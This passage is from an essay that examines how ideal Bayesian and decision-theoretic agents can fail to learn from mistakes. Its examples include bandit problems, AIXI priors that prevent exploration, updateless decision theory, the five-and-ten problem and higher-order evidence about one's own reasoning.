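Realisability is hardest to satisfy when the agent is part of the environment it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a complete model of such an environment would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. A physical agent is also much smaller than its surroundings, so it can't store even one fully accurate hypothesis about them.

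*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* adds that an agent can't specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A reader replied that learning doesn't always require the agent to run its hypotheses. For example, a learner might need to find out whether a function gives the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate for a large network, but the learner can tell them apart by asking for the function's value on a network in which every point is connected to every other. The first function would give the number of points, and the second would give 1. Another commenter thought such cases were too contrived to justify assuming realisability in the real world.

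Some difficulties would remain even with unlimited computing power. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. If the builders can see the map and want to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate. A similar problem arises in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where each player tries to predict the other. If each does so by simulating the other's reasoning, each simulation contains another, and neither player reaches an answer. Game theorists say a player's prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive credence to how the other player actually behaves.

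Agents can have accurate beliefs about one another without an endless regress if they use a mathematical device called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no ordinary program can settle, such as what another program will eventually do. A reflective oracle can also answer questions about programs that consult it, including the agents themselves. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random.

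*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this device to build a theory of Bayesian agents that belong to the world they predict. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, so the agents must predict their own actions as well as their observations. The hypotheses cover all computable universes, and Meulemans and colleagues claim to prove that these agents satisfy the grain-of-truth condition. If they do, their predictions converge to the truth even though the other agents are learning about them at the same time.

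An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. This means two identical agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Orthodox game theory recommends betrayal, but an agent that knows it is facing its own copy can expect the copy to make the same choice, so it prefers to cooperate.

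This would solve the problem of self-reference for ideal agents, but not the problem of size. Demski and Garrabrant had already objected that agents based on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, and the agents in the new theory are also idealised.

Even an agent that satisfies realisability can remain wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently. If it sticks to one policy, it will come to predict accurately what happens under that policy, but not necessarily under others. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents end up close to making the best response to their own beliefs, which may not be the best response to the world.

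## Wrong choices that an optimal agent never discovers

Many choices prevent an agent from getting the evidence that would show they were wrong. Someone who stops going to a restaurant, for example, stops finding out what its food is like, whereas someone who leaves an umbrella at home still finds out whether it rains. An ideal agent takes this into account and will sometimes try an option that looks slightly worse in order to learn about it. But it will give up only so much for information, so it can have good reason to abandon an option that is actually better, and never find out that it was better.

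### Giving up on a good option

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each round, a setup statisticians call a bandit problem. The safe option always pays 0.5. The risky option pays either 1 or nothing, and its chance of paying in any round is 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. At first the agent thinks the risky option is equally likely to be good or bad.

The agent has a discount factor of 0.5, so it values a payment in the next round half as much as the same payment now. Taking the safe option forever is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1.

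Each success multiplies the odds that the risky option is good by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each failure divides them by 4. The agent's credence therefore depends only on how far successes are ahead of failures:

| Successes minus failures | Credence that the option is good | Expected payment next round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.32 |

At the start both options have the same expected payment, but only the risky one provides information, so the agent tries it. If the first trial fails, the agent has to decide whether to try again:

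1. Another trial pays 0.32 on average.
2. Suppose, generously, that this one trial would also reveal for certain whether the option is good. If it is, the agent can expect 0.8 a round from then on, which is worth 1.6. If not, the agent goes back to the safe option, which is worth 1. The average is 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.12, or 0.56 after discounting by one round.
3. So another trial is worth at most 0.32 + 0.56 = 0.88.
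4. The safe option is worth 1.

The agent should therefore quit as soon as failures exceed successes by one. After that it learns nothing more about the risky option, so its credence stays at 0.2 and it never goes back.

Let r be the probability that the agent eventually quits when the option is good. The first trial fails with probability 0.2, and the agent quits at once. It succeeds with probability 0.8, and the agent then quits only if its successes go from one ahead of its failures to one behind. That takes two drops of one, each with probability r, so r = 0.2 + 0.8r². The solutions are 1/4 and 1, and r is 1/4 because successes tend to outnumber failures when the option is good. This optimal agent therefore abandons a good option forever one time in four.

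A more patient agent gains more from finding a good option, so it puts up with more failures. To fall k behind, it has to drop by one k times, which has a probability of (1/4)ᵏ. Working out the best stopping point for several discount factors gives these results:

| Discount factor | Failures exceed successes by | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
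| 0.98 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.995 | 4 | 0.4% |

The chance falls quickly, but no discount factor below 1 brings it to zero.

Economists have known about this since 1974, when Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* described a seller choosing from a limited set of prices without knowing how customers will respond. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy is not certain to find the best price. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider range of problems and found that under general conditions the agent's credences settle down, but not necessarily on the truth. Learning everything eventually is optimal in only some of these problems.

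### Was it a mistake to quit?

Quitting a good option is a lasting outcome error, since the agent gets 0.5 a round when it could have averaged 0.8. It isn't a decision error, because quitting was worth 1 and another trial was worth at most 0.88. It isn't a model error either, because the agent considered the true hypothesis from the start and still gives it a credence of 0.2. This agent has too little evidence, unlike the agent betting on a fair coin, which had plenty of evidence but only two hypotheses, both wrong.

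The agent's credence is also well calibrated. Given 1,000 good options and 1,000 bad ones, the agent eventually abandons 250 of the good ones and all of the bad ones, because a bad option's failures are certain to get ahead at some point. Of the 1,250 options it abandons, one in five is good, which matches its credence that an option was good when it abandoned it.

Even before the first round, the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 × 0.25, or one in eight, to abandoning a good option forever. Unlike Dawid's forecaster, it is not certain of being right in the long run, because it knows that it will stop collecting evidence.

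Good's theorem doesn't apply here because it covers only free information, and each trial after the first failure costs the agent 0.18 in expected payment. If a neighbour kept playing the risky option and told the agent the results, the agent would use them, and would switch back if the option turned out to be good.

An agent that occasionally checks again can do almost as well as the optimal one. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that there is always a policy that comes as close as we like to the optimal one and still allows the agent to learn anything its observations could reveal. In the two-option example, suppose that after quitting the agent tries the risky option again in round 20 and every tenth round after that. Each trial lowers the expected payment by at most 0.3, but by round 20 the agent has discounted that loss 19 times, dividing it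 by about 524,000. The total loss from all these trials is less than a millionth of a unit. Because the agent makes infinitely many of them, it is certain to discover eventually whether the option is good.

So the difference between eventually learning the truth and never learning it is worth less than a millionth of a unit to this agent. The value is this small because of the discount factor, which is part of the agent's aims, and it seems absurd to anyone who cares equally about every round. Easley and Kiefer found other nearly optimal policies that behave very differently in the long run, so following a nearly optimal policy does not guarantee learning either.

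According to the argument against learning from mistakes, an ideal agent makes no mistakes that it can learn from. That conclusion is true in this case, but the argument's explanation for it is wrong. The agent did make a mistake, in the sense of an outcome error, and would correct it at once if it had the evidence.

### A price that teaches nothing

In the two-option example the agent stops learning suddenly. Learning can also fade away while the agent keeps making observations. Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, discuss a shop that McLennan (1984), in *Price dispersion and incomplete learning in the long run*, used to show this. Each customer hears a price and either buys one item or leaves. The shopkeeper considers two hypotheses about how customers respond to prices. With some convenient numbers, the chances of a sale and the average revenue per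 customer might be:

| Price | Sensitive customers | Less sensitive customers |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 54%, $4.86 | 52%, $4.68 |
| $10 | 48%, $4.80 | 48%, $4.80 |
| $11 | 42%, $4.62 | 44%, $4.84 |

The best price is $9 if customers are sensitive to price and $11 if they are less sensitive. But at $10 the chance of a sale is 48 percent in both cases, so the shopkeeper learns nothing about their sensitivity from whether a customer buys.

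Suppose first that the shopkeeper cares only about revenue from the current customer. The best price then depends on the shopkeeper's credence that customers are sensitive, and it is $10 at a credence of 0.4. As the credence approaches 0.4, the price approaches $10 and each customer reveals less. With these numbers, no customer moves the credence by much more than 2 percent of its distance from 0.4. A shopkeeper who starts at 0.7 can therefore approach 0.4 but never pass it.

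The credence is a martingale, so in the long run it settles. It can settle only at 0.4 or 1, where customers' choices provide no more information. Its expected value stays at 0.7, halfway between the two, so each has a probability of one half. If customers are sensitive, the shopkeeper finds this out with a probability of 5/7. If they are less sensitive, the shopkeeper never finds out, because the credence would have to fall below 0.4. The price then drifts towards $10, and the shop loses about 4 cents per customer forever.

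A shopkeeper who cares about later customers has a reason to experiment with more informative prices. But McLennan showed that even someone who gives the future a small positive weight may get stuck in this way. A very patient shopkeeper would not, because a nearly uninformative price is generally a bad choice when there is a long future in which to use what a more informative price would reveal. The best policy then skips prices near $10.

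In a preliminary draft circulated in 2012, Loertscher and McLennan extended the result to any finite number of hypotheses. In their version, the agent's credences can pass the critical point, but credences near it tend to move toward it. This is because the size of each step is roughly proportional to the distance from that point. If one observation halves the distance and another increases it by half, the agent ends up at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of its original distance, so over time it gets closer. This argument fails if the observations mostly move the credences sideways rather than toward or away from the point, which is possible when there are three or more hypotheses.

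Loertscher and McLennan expect such prices to exist mainly when each observation has only two possible results, such as a sale or no sale. With more possible results, there is usually no single price at which the hypotheses make the same predictions about all of them. But they describe an exception that seems quite realistic, in which the law has fixed the price for years and the shopkeeper then becomes free to change it. By then, the shopkeeper has already ruled out every hypothesis that made wrong predictions at the old price. The remaining hypotheses all make the same predictions there, so staying at that price teaches the shopkeeper almost nothing.

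### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the hot stove effect after this kind of experience in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They argue that people and organisations that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially if those options are risky or unfamiliar. Observers may then attribute this bias to a fear of risk when it came from how these people learned.

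The effect arises because a learner keeps choosing a bad option that starts well, and soon discovers that it is bad, but avoids a good option that starts badly and so learns nothing more about it. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell describes this as learners correcting their overestimates but not their underestimates. Denrell also shows that the effect occurs even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely but just chooses it less often when it seems worse.

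The ideal agent in the two-option example has the same asymmetry in its choices, because it abandons a quarter of the good options but never sticks with a bad one. But its credences are not biased as a simpler learner's are. Suppose the simpler learner estimates each option's value by its average payment so far. It tries 1,000 good and 1,000 bad options once each, and 1,000 of them fail. It estimates that the failed options are worth nothing and drops them, although 200 of them are good and the 1,000 would pay an average of 0.32 a round. The ideal agent also drops them, but it correctly estimates their value at 0.32 a round because it accounts for the chance that an option that failed once is good.

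So an ideal agent can suffer from the hot stove effect without being wrong on average about the options it avoids. It underestimates the good ones and overestimates the bad ones, and these errors cancel out.

Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory, but these protections have drawbacks. Suppose an agent quits only when failures exceed successes by two instead of one. Its chance of abandoning a good option falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent, but it tries each bad option 3.3 times on average instead of 1.7. For the agent with a discount factor of 0.5, the extra trials of bad options outweigh the benefit.

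### Choices that cannot be undone

An agent that has abandoned a good option could still go back to it, but it cannot leave a trap, which is a state that permanently worsens its prospects.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 in every round, and the other leads to a room that gives none. Either door locks permanently behind the agent. In one possible environment the room with the reward is on the left, and in the other it is on the right.

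Learning theorists measure an agent's performance by its regret, the gap between what it earned and what the best policy would have earned. If the agent goes left with probability q, its expected regret after 1,000 rounds is 1,000 × (1 − q) when the good room is on the left and 1,000 × q when it is on the right. These add up to 1,000 whatever q is, so however well the agent reasons, its expected regret is 500 or more in at least one environment. To prove that an algorithm will have low regret in every environment it might face, theorists have to rule out traps like these.

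An ideal agent with a credence of 0.6 that the good room is on the left will go left. If it is wrong, it finds out in the first round, when it gets nothing. Unlike the agent that abandoned the risky option, it knows what it did wrong, but it can no longer correct the mistake. The lesson could still help another agent that has yet to choose a door.

The agent should learn before it chooses, if it can do so safely. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good room is worth 10, so going left is worth 6. If the agent could look through a keyhole first, it would be certain of getting 10, so it should be willing to give up as much as 4 in reward for the look. People often handle danger this way, for example by prodding a strange object with a stick before picking it up. But this works only if the agent's hypotheses connect what it can safely test with what it can't.

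### A prior that rules out exploring

Marcus Hutter combined expected utility with Solomonoff's prior to define AIXI, an idealised agent that always acts to maximise its expected reward. It satisfies realisability in any computable environment. Even so, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that some priors of this kind keep AIXI from ever exploring, so it may never find the best actions.

A small example shows how a prior can do this. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1, and AIXI has a routine that always gives a reward of 0.5. It has a credence of 0.6 that the world is just as it seems, except that any departure from the routine will bring a reward of 0 in every later round.

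1. If this punishment hypothesis is true, departing from the routine earns nothing.
2. If it is false, which has a credence of 0.4, departing earns at most 1 a round.
3. So departing is worth at most 0.4 a round on average, and the routine is worth 0.5.

AIXI therefore keeps to the routine. As long as it does, the punishment hypothesis correctly predicts everything that happens, so AIXI's credence in it never falls. AIXI could refute the hypothesis only by departing from the routine, but its credence in the hypothesis makes that seem too dangerous. If the routine gave a reward of 0.9, a credence of just over 0.1 in the punishment hypothesis would stop AIXI from exploring.

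The log-loss bound doesn't help here, because it covers only predictions of what actually happens.

One objection is that this prior is contrived, because Solomonoff's prior favours short programs, and a program for a world with an added punishment should be longer than one for the same world without it. If it were 20 bits longer, it would get only about a millionth as much credence. However, a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone can design a language in which the program for the punishment hypothesis is very short. To exclude such languages, we would need a standard of simplicity that doesn't depend on the choice of language.

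In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that there is a good basis for the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. The measure averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Dominitz and Manski call the word "simplicity" rather vague, and they know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real.

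It is also hard to say that AIXI should explore more, because some environments contain traps, and an agent that tries everything will eventually fall into one. An agent that keeps to the routine makes the same observations whether or not its fear is justified.

### Keeping to the policy that the prior favoured

The agents discussed so far fail to correct a mistake because they lack evidence or get it too late. An updateless agent can fail to change what it does even when it has the evidence and time to use it. Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whatever policy it would have committed to at some earlier time. A policy here is a plan for what to do after each possible observation.

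In most situations this makes no difference. For example, the plan the walker would choose before looking at the barometer is also what the walker would do after looking. The plan and the later action differ when the agent's reward in one situation depends on what it would have done in another.

Suppose an agent is about to wake up in one of two towns. In the first, a collector asks it for $100 every day. In the second, a benefactor who can predict its behaviour gives it $10,000 for every day it would have paid the collector. The agent assigns a 5 percent probability to waking up in the benefactor's town. The policy of paying then has an expected value of 0.05 × 10,000 − 0.95 × 100 = $405 a day, compared with zero for the policy of refusing.

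The agent wakes up and sees that it is in the collector's town. An ideal agent conditionalises on this and refuses to pay, because paying would now only cost it money. The updateless agent pays $100 every day for the rest of its life, even though it is certain it will never get anything back.

This may be reasonable if 5 percent was a sensible credence. But suppose it came from a badly chosen prior, and a better one would have given the benefactor's town a credence of one in a million. The better prior would have led the agent to refuse, because paying is worthwhile only if the credence is above 1 in 101. The updateless agent can't correct this by looking around, because its policy already specified what to do on seeing the collector. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a post that criticises the theory, argues more generally that priors that don't capture something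 about reality are just mistaken beliefs, from which an updateless agent may never recover.

The problem gets worse the further back the agent goes to choose its policy. In the version the post considers strongest, the agent should choose as if from before its own creation, when it knew nothing about the universe except perhaps what pure reason can establish. Wei Dai's theory also has the agent rely on its earlier beliefs about mathematics, so an agent that was once wrong about a calculation could follow a bad strategy forever. An ideal agent would not have this second problem because it is logically omniscient.

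Defenders of updateless decision theory can reply that the agent would gladly have signed a contract to pay the collector if offered one the night before. According to the post, Abram Demski emphasises that the theory aims to make such contracts unnecessary. On this view, any fault lies in the prior, not in following the policy. The remedy would be a better prior, perhaps one under which almost all commitments look bad until the agent knows more. The post's author would like to see such a prior but does not know of one.

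Another remedy is to choose the policy from a later time, when the agent already knows the basic facts about its world. According to the post, a real agent can't simply make all its commitments at that time, because it can't think through every possible commitment at once and may realise only later which ones would have been valuable.

An ideal agent can think through all of them at once, so if it could bind itself the night before, its credence of 5 percent would lead it to do so. It would then have to pay the collector every day, just like the updateless agent. The post concedes a similar problem with its preferred alternative, an agent that makes commitments using everything it currently knows. If such an agent can modify itself as soon as it exists, it may commit itself before it has learned anything. So conditionalisation protects an agent from its prior only if the agent remains free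 to act on what it learns.

The defence is convincing only as far as the prior can be trusted. An agent with a good prior does better, on average across all the situations it might have faced, by keeping to its policy. But someone who worries that the prior may be badly wrong will want an agent that can override the prior using later evidence.

### Outcomes that no one can observe

When an agent takes the safe option, it never sees how the risky option would have turned out in that round. It can try the risky option in the next round, but it can learn about the missed round from the result only by assuming that the chance of success stays the same. Dominitz and Manski argue that these missing outcomes are a basic obstacle to good decisions, and that neither more calculation nor more data of the same kind can remove it.

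The main case is the choice of medical and social treatments. We can observe what happens to a patient under the treatment they receive, but it is logically impossible to observe what would have happened to the same patient at the same time under another. Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that the uncertainty would remain even with unlimited observations.

Suppose doctors give treatment A to 60 percent of their patients and treatment B to the other 40 percent. Of those given A, 70 percent recover, and of those given B, 50 percent recover. An agent wants to know what percentage of all patients would recover if everyone received A, and what percentage if everyone received B. Patients who received A and recovered make up 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 percent of the total. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 percent who received B might have recovered with A. Without further assumptions,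 the figure for A lies between 42 and 82 percent. The same reasoning puts the figure for B between 20 and 80 percent. The ranges overlap so much that A could be much better or much worse than B, and records of a million more patients would not narrow them.

Assumptions can narrow them:

| Assumption about patients who did not get a treatment | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42–82% | 20–80% |
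| Their recovery rate would be within 10 points of those who did | 66–74% | 44–56% |
| Their recovery rate would be the same as for those who did | 70% | 50% |

Either of the last two assumptions makes A the better treatment. But if doctors gave A mainly to healthier patients, both assumptions could be false. Dominitz and Manski refer to a "law of decreasing credibility", by which conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

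An ideal agent has credences about the missing outcomes, so it can always calculate an expected recovery rate and choose a treatment. But the patient records can't correct this part of its prior. Suppose one agent thinks that 80 percent of the patients who received B would have recovered with A, and another thinks that only 10 percent would have. Their estimates of A's overall recovery rate are then 74 and 46 percent. If they disagree only about this, conditionalising on the same records will never bring them to agree. Dominitz and Manski object to relying on a prior here, because there is often little credible basis for choosing one. They favour rules that need no prior, such as choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, although they accept that no single rule is clearly best.

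If the agent can decide who gets which treatment, it can do better by assigning treatments at random. The two groups will then be similar on average, which justifies the assumption in the last row of the table. The agent will know the average outcome patients would have had under the other treatment, though not each patient's. Dominitz and Manski point out that real trials rarely work this well, because some patients don't take their assigned treatment and others drop out, so some outcomes are missing again.

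They conclude that intelligence, in decisions like these, is mostly the ability to judge which possibilities are realistic, rather than to calculate. They see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will be better at this than people, though they do not rule out that some future system will find an approach no one can imagine now. The ideal agent of decision theory calculates perfectly, but its definition does not require good judgement about what it cannot observe.

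## Whether an ideal agent can suspect its own reasoning

So far, the ideal agent has gone wrong only because of its evidence, its luck or its prior. People also find faults in their own reasoning and learn to allow for them. The ideal agent has no such faults by definition, but the definition doesn't settle whether the agent is certain of that. An agent that is certain has trouble even comparing two acts, while one that doubts its own reasoning may have to give up its certainty about logic or its interest in free information.

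### Acts that have no chance of happening

The agent in the umbrella example leaves its umbrella at home because carrying it has an expected utility of −0.2. If the agent is certain that it always picks the better act, its credence that it will carry the umbrella is zero.

Some versions of decision theory define an act's expected utility as the utility the agent expects given that it performs the act. Calculating this involves dividing by the agent's credence in the act, so for an act the agent is certain it won't perform, we would divide zero by zero. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, points out that a perfectly rational agent therefore has nothing to compare its chosen act with. The earlier calculation avoided this problem because packing an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so we could use the agent's unconditional credence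 in rain. When the result does depend on the act, the agent needs another way to work out what would happen if it acted differently.

Pruss is not entirely satisfied with the reply that real people always have some chance of choosing badly. Someone offered a choice between a doughnut and a year of torture may have no chance of choosing the torture, and it would be odd if that made the choice hard to call rational. The reply also doesn't help with Good's theorem about free information, which holds only for perfectly rational agents. The theorem is still correct as mathematics, but to apply it we have to make sense of an agent that is certain to choose the best act. Pruss suggests that we could treat this agent as the limit of a series of agents that are less and less likely to choose badly, though he would prefer not to need this.

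The suggestion works in the umbrella case. Suppose the agent packs the umbrella by mistake with probability ε, whatever the weather. Its credence in packing it and rain is 0.2ε, and its credence in packing it at all is ε. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.2 for any ε above zero, so the expected utility of carrying the umbrella is −0.2.

### Blaming the world

An agent that is certain it never slips also has to accept unlikely explanations for its own odd behaviour. Suppose it remembers that the barometer fell, but finds on the mountain that the umbrella is not in its bag. A friend considers two explanations, that the agent forgot the umbrella or that someone took it out of the bag. The friend's prior credences in these were 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Either would fully explain the missing umbrella, so the friend is now about 91 percent confident that the agent forgot it.

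The agent gave zero credence to forgetting, so it becomes certain that someone took the umbrella. It would be just as certain if its earlier credence in a theft had been one in a billion.

An ideal agent that concludes someone took its umbrella is right, because it never forgets. The same reasoning would mislead an agent that is only nearly ideal, or that was ideal until something damaged it. Such an agent would blame each of its mistakes on a thief, a trick or a faulty instrument, and would never think of checking its own memory.

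### Slips in games

Game theorists often avoid acts with zero probability by giving every move a small chance of error, an idea of Reinhard Selten's known as the trembling hand. A short game shows what this assumes. Two players take turns, and each turn offers a choice between stopping the game and passing:

1. The first player can stop, which pays the first player 2 and the second player 0.
2. If the first player passes, the second player can stop, which pays the first player 1 and the second player 3.
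3. If both have passed, the first player can stop, which pays 4 and 2, or pass, which pays 3 and 5.

Ideal players reason backwards from the end. The first player would stop at the last turn to get 4 instead of 3. Knowing this, the second player would stop at the turn before to get 3 instead of 2. The first player therefore stops at the start to get 2 instead of 1.

Suppose the first player passes. The second player was certain that this would not happen and must now explain it. If the pass was a random slip, it is no evidence about the first player's next move, and the second player should stop. But the first player might tend to pass, and if the chance of another pass is above one third, the second player does better by passing. A clever first player could pass on purpose to seem prone to passing, then stop at the last turn and earn 4 instead of 2.

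What ideal players should do depends on how they would explain an act that ideal players never perform. In the trembling-hand model, every such act is an unrelated accident, but in real life, someone who has just made a strange move is often more likely than other people to make another.

Slips can also make an act look worse than it is. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. It would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do other harmful things. Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and the damage would cost the agent 100. Given that it goes right, it expects 10 − 100 = −90, so it goes left. It has confused the effects of going right with the effects of being damaged. Because it always goes left, it never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake.

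### Taking five dollars instead of ten

The five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can make this kind of mistake even with no uncertainty. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent is a computer program and knows its own code and the rules of its world. It searches for a proof that "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", for some amounts x and y. If it finds one with x larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

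Given enough time to search, this agent takes the five. The reason involves statement P, "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P. The agent will find it and take the five.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
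4. So if there is a proof of P, then P is true. The agent's own logic is strong enough to prove this.
5. By a result called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.
6. So there is a proof of P, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

Every step of the reasoning is valid, and the agent gets exactly the five dollars it predicted, so it sees no failed prediction that could reveal its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent can't escape this error by learning or thinking more.

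The example is admittedly rigged slightly, because the agent takes the ten by default and the five only if it finds a proof. An agent that looks for any proof about the two acts, starting with the shortest, would take the ten in this simple world. But misleading proofs can be short, and in a world that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be a misleading one. A little uncertainty often doesn't help either. An agent that is 95 percent certain it faces this problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

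A logically omniscient agent has an especially hard time avoiding the problem. If it knows its own code, it also knows what it will do, since that follows from the code. People can also know what they will do, but this rarely confuses them. Someone sure of taking the ten might think "I'd have to be blind to take the five" and still see that taking the five is worse.

Exploration gives the agent evidence about acts it would otherwise avoid. If it picks a bill at random in a small share of its choices, it will sometimes take the ten and see that it is worth ten dollars. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its normal choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent do something else when it becomes too sure of its next act. An agent with this rule sometimes takes an act that it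 considers worse, so it is no longer an ideal agent.

Exploration also shows the agent only what happens when it acts unexpectedly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a habit, the interviewer will see this in its code and won't hire it.

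### The pilot and the proof

Philosophers call evidence about the quality of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* is an eyewitness who confidently identifies someone, then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. It seems the witness should be less confident, but it is unclear how this general finding should count against having seen the person up close.

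The conflict is sharper when the reasoning is mathematical. Suppose a pilot is 23 minutes from an airport, the engine burns 17 litres a minute and the tank holds 400 litres. The pilot correctly calculates that the flight needs 391 litres. A warning light then shows that the cabin may have lost pressure. Lack of oxygen impairs reasoning, but people affected by it often feel fine. The pilot might think there is an even chance of being impaired, and that such calculations come out right 99 percent of the time with enough oxygen and 60 percent without. The pilot's confidence in the answer should then be about 80 percent, and it would be wise to land somewhere closer.

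An ideal agent can't respond in this way. Its credence in 23 × 17 = 391 is 1, and conditionalising on the warning leaves it at 1. One might say that it should stay there. As Schwarz notes, an ideal agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows, so it doesn't use reasoning to extend its knowledge. A warning about bad reasoning would then concern something the agent never does.

Christensen thinks the problem is deeper. In one of his examples, a man proves a theorem and checks the proof several times. A trusted colleague then says that someone has been drugging people's coffee. The drug makes 99 percent of people prone to errors in reasoning that they don't notice, and the other 1 percent are immune. The man happens to be immune, and his proof is correct. Three attractive ideals now conflict:

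- His credences should be coherent, so he should be certain of the theorem.
- His credences should fit his evidence, so he should think that he is probably impaired.
- His confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable he thinks his reasoning was, so he should have doubts about the theorem.

Christensen argues that an agent that reasons perfectly has the same problem. That it reasons perfectly is a fact about the world, so it would need evidence to believe it. Never having made a mistake doesn't rule out making one today, and an impaired agent may feel that it is thinking clearly. If the agent doubts its own reasoning even slightly, it shouldn't be completely certain of the theorem.

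The most direct reply is that the proof shows the theorem is true, and so also shows that the agent isn't mistaken in believing it. Christensen answers that someone who knew about the drug could reason the same way but shouldn't. An agent that reasoned like this about 10,000 theorems would also conclude that it was extraordinarily reliable, without checking its results against anything else. He compares this to a driver who tests a fuel gauge by comparing its readings with beliefs about the fuel that came from the gauge itself.

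The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel held that ideal agents are certain of their own coherence, and noted that an agent without this certainty will accept losing bets. For example, a coherent agent with a credence of 0.01 that it is incoherent should accept a bet that wins it $100 if it is incoherent and loses it $1 if it is coherent. It expects to gain a cent, but because it is coherent, it will lose the dollar, and anyone who can inspect its credences knows this in advance. Christensen replies that logic does not guarantee the loss, because the bookmaker wins only by knowing a fact about the agent that the agent does not know for certain.

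Some philosophers conclude from such cases that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience. Christensen keeps coherence as an ideal, but one that we may have to balance against others, as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. He still finds coherent agents useful for studying how logic should constrain credences, but he would no longer call them ideally rational.

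This leaves open how much doubt the warning or the drug should cause, and we can't work it out by conditionalisation. We could instead ask how likely a sentence is to be true, given that the agent seems to have proved it and may have been drugged. But then only the appearance of a proof would matter, not whether the proof is correct. Christensen imagines a good reasoner and a poor one who reach the same conclusion and have the same opinion of their own abilities. He thinks the good reasoner's belief is more rational, and this approach has trouble explaining why.

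### An agent that thinks it is usually wrong

The pilot's reasoning may be unreliable, meaning that it does not track the truth well. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish this from being anti-reliable, which means tending to be wrong. If a friend gets 80 percent of yes-or-no questions on some subject wrong, you can get 80 percent right by believing the opposite of what the friend believes.

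You can't correct your own final beliefs by reversing them. Suppose you believe the answer to a question is yes, and you learn that 80 percent of your beliefs on the subject are false. If you switch to no, that becomes your belief, and what you learned applies to it too. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, reports that Egan and Elga conclude it is never rational to believe oneself an anti-expert.

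A coherent agent that knows its own credences can't expect to get more than 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong. If its credence in yes is 0.7, its credence that it is wrong to favour yes is 0.3. Whichever answer it favours, its credence that it is wrong can't be above one half. It can still think it quite likely that it is wrong about all 100 questions. For example, someone who forecasts heads on ten tosses of a coin that has either two heads or two tails will get all ten right or all ten wrong.

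This limit holds whatever the evidence. Suppose a device makes people believe they are in a certain brain state exactly when they are not. An agent has watched the device work on 1,000 people, and then someone uses it on the agent. If the agent believes it is in the state, its credence that the device worked equals its credence that it is not in the state, which is below one half. If it doesn't believe it is in the state, its credence that the device worked equals its credence that it is in the state, which is at most one half. The agent may be almost certain that the device would work on anyone else, but it must think there is at least an even chance that the device failed on itself.

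It is hard to accept that 1,000 successes should count for so little. To give that evidence its full weight, the agent would have to be unsure of what it believes or become incoherent.

Bommarito objects that thinking of oneself as an anti-expert can make real people more rational. For example, someone who believes that their judgements of strangers are usually wrong might therefore make an effort to get to know people. This is a good objection if Egan and Elga's conclusion is about people, but it doesn't apply to an ideal agent, which would treat its first impression of a stranger as a hunch and correct for it before forming a final credence.

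### Mistakes about what rationality requires

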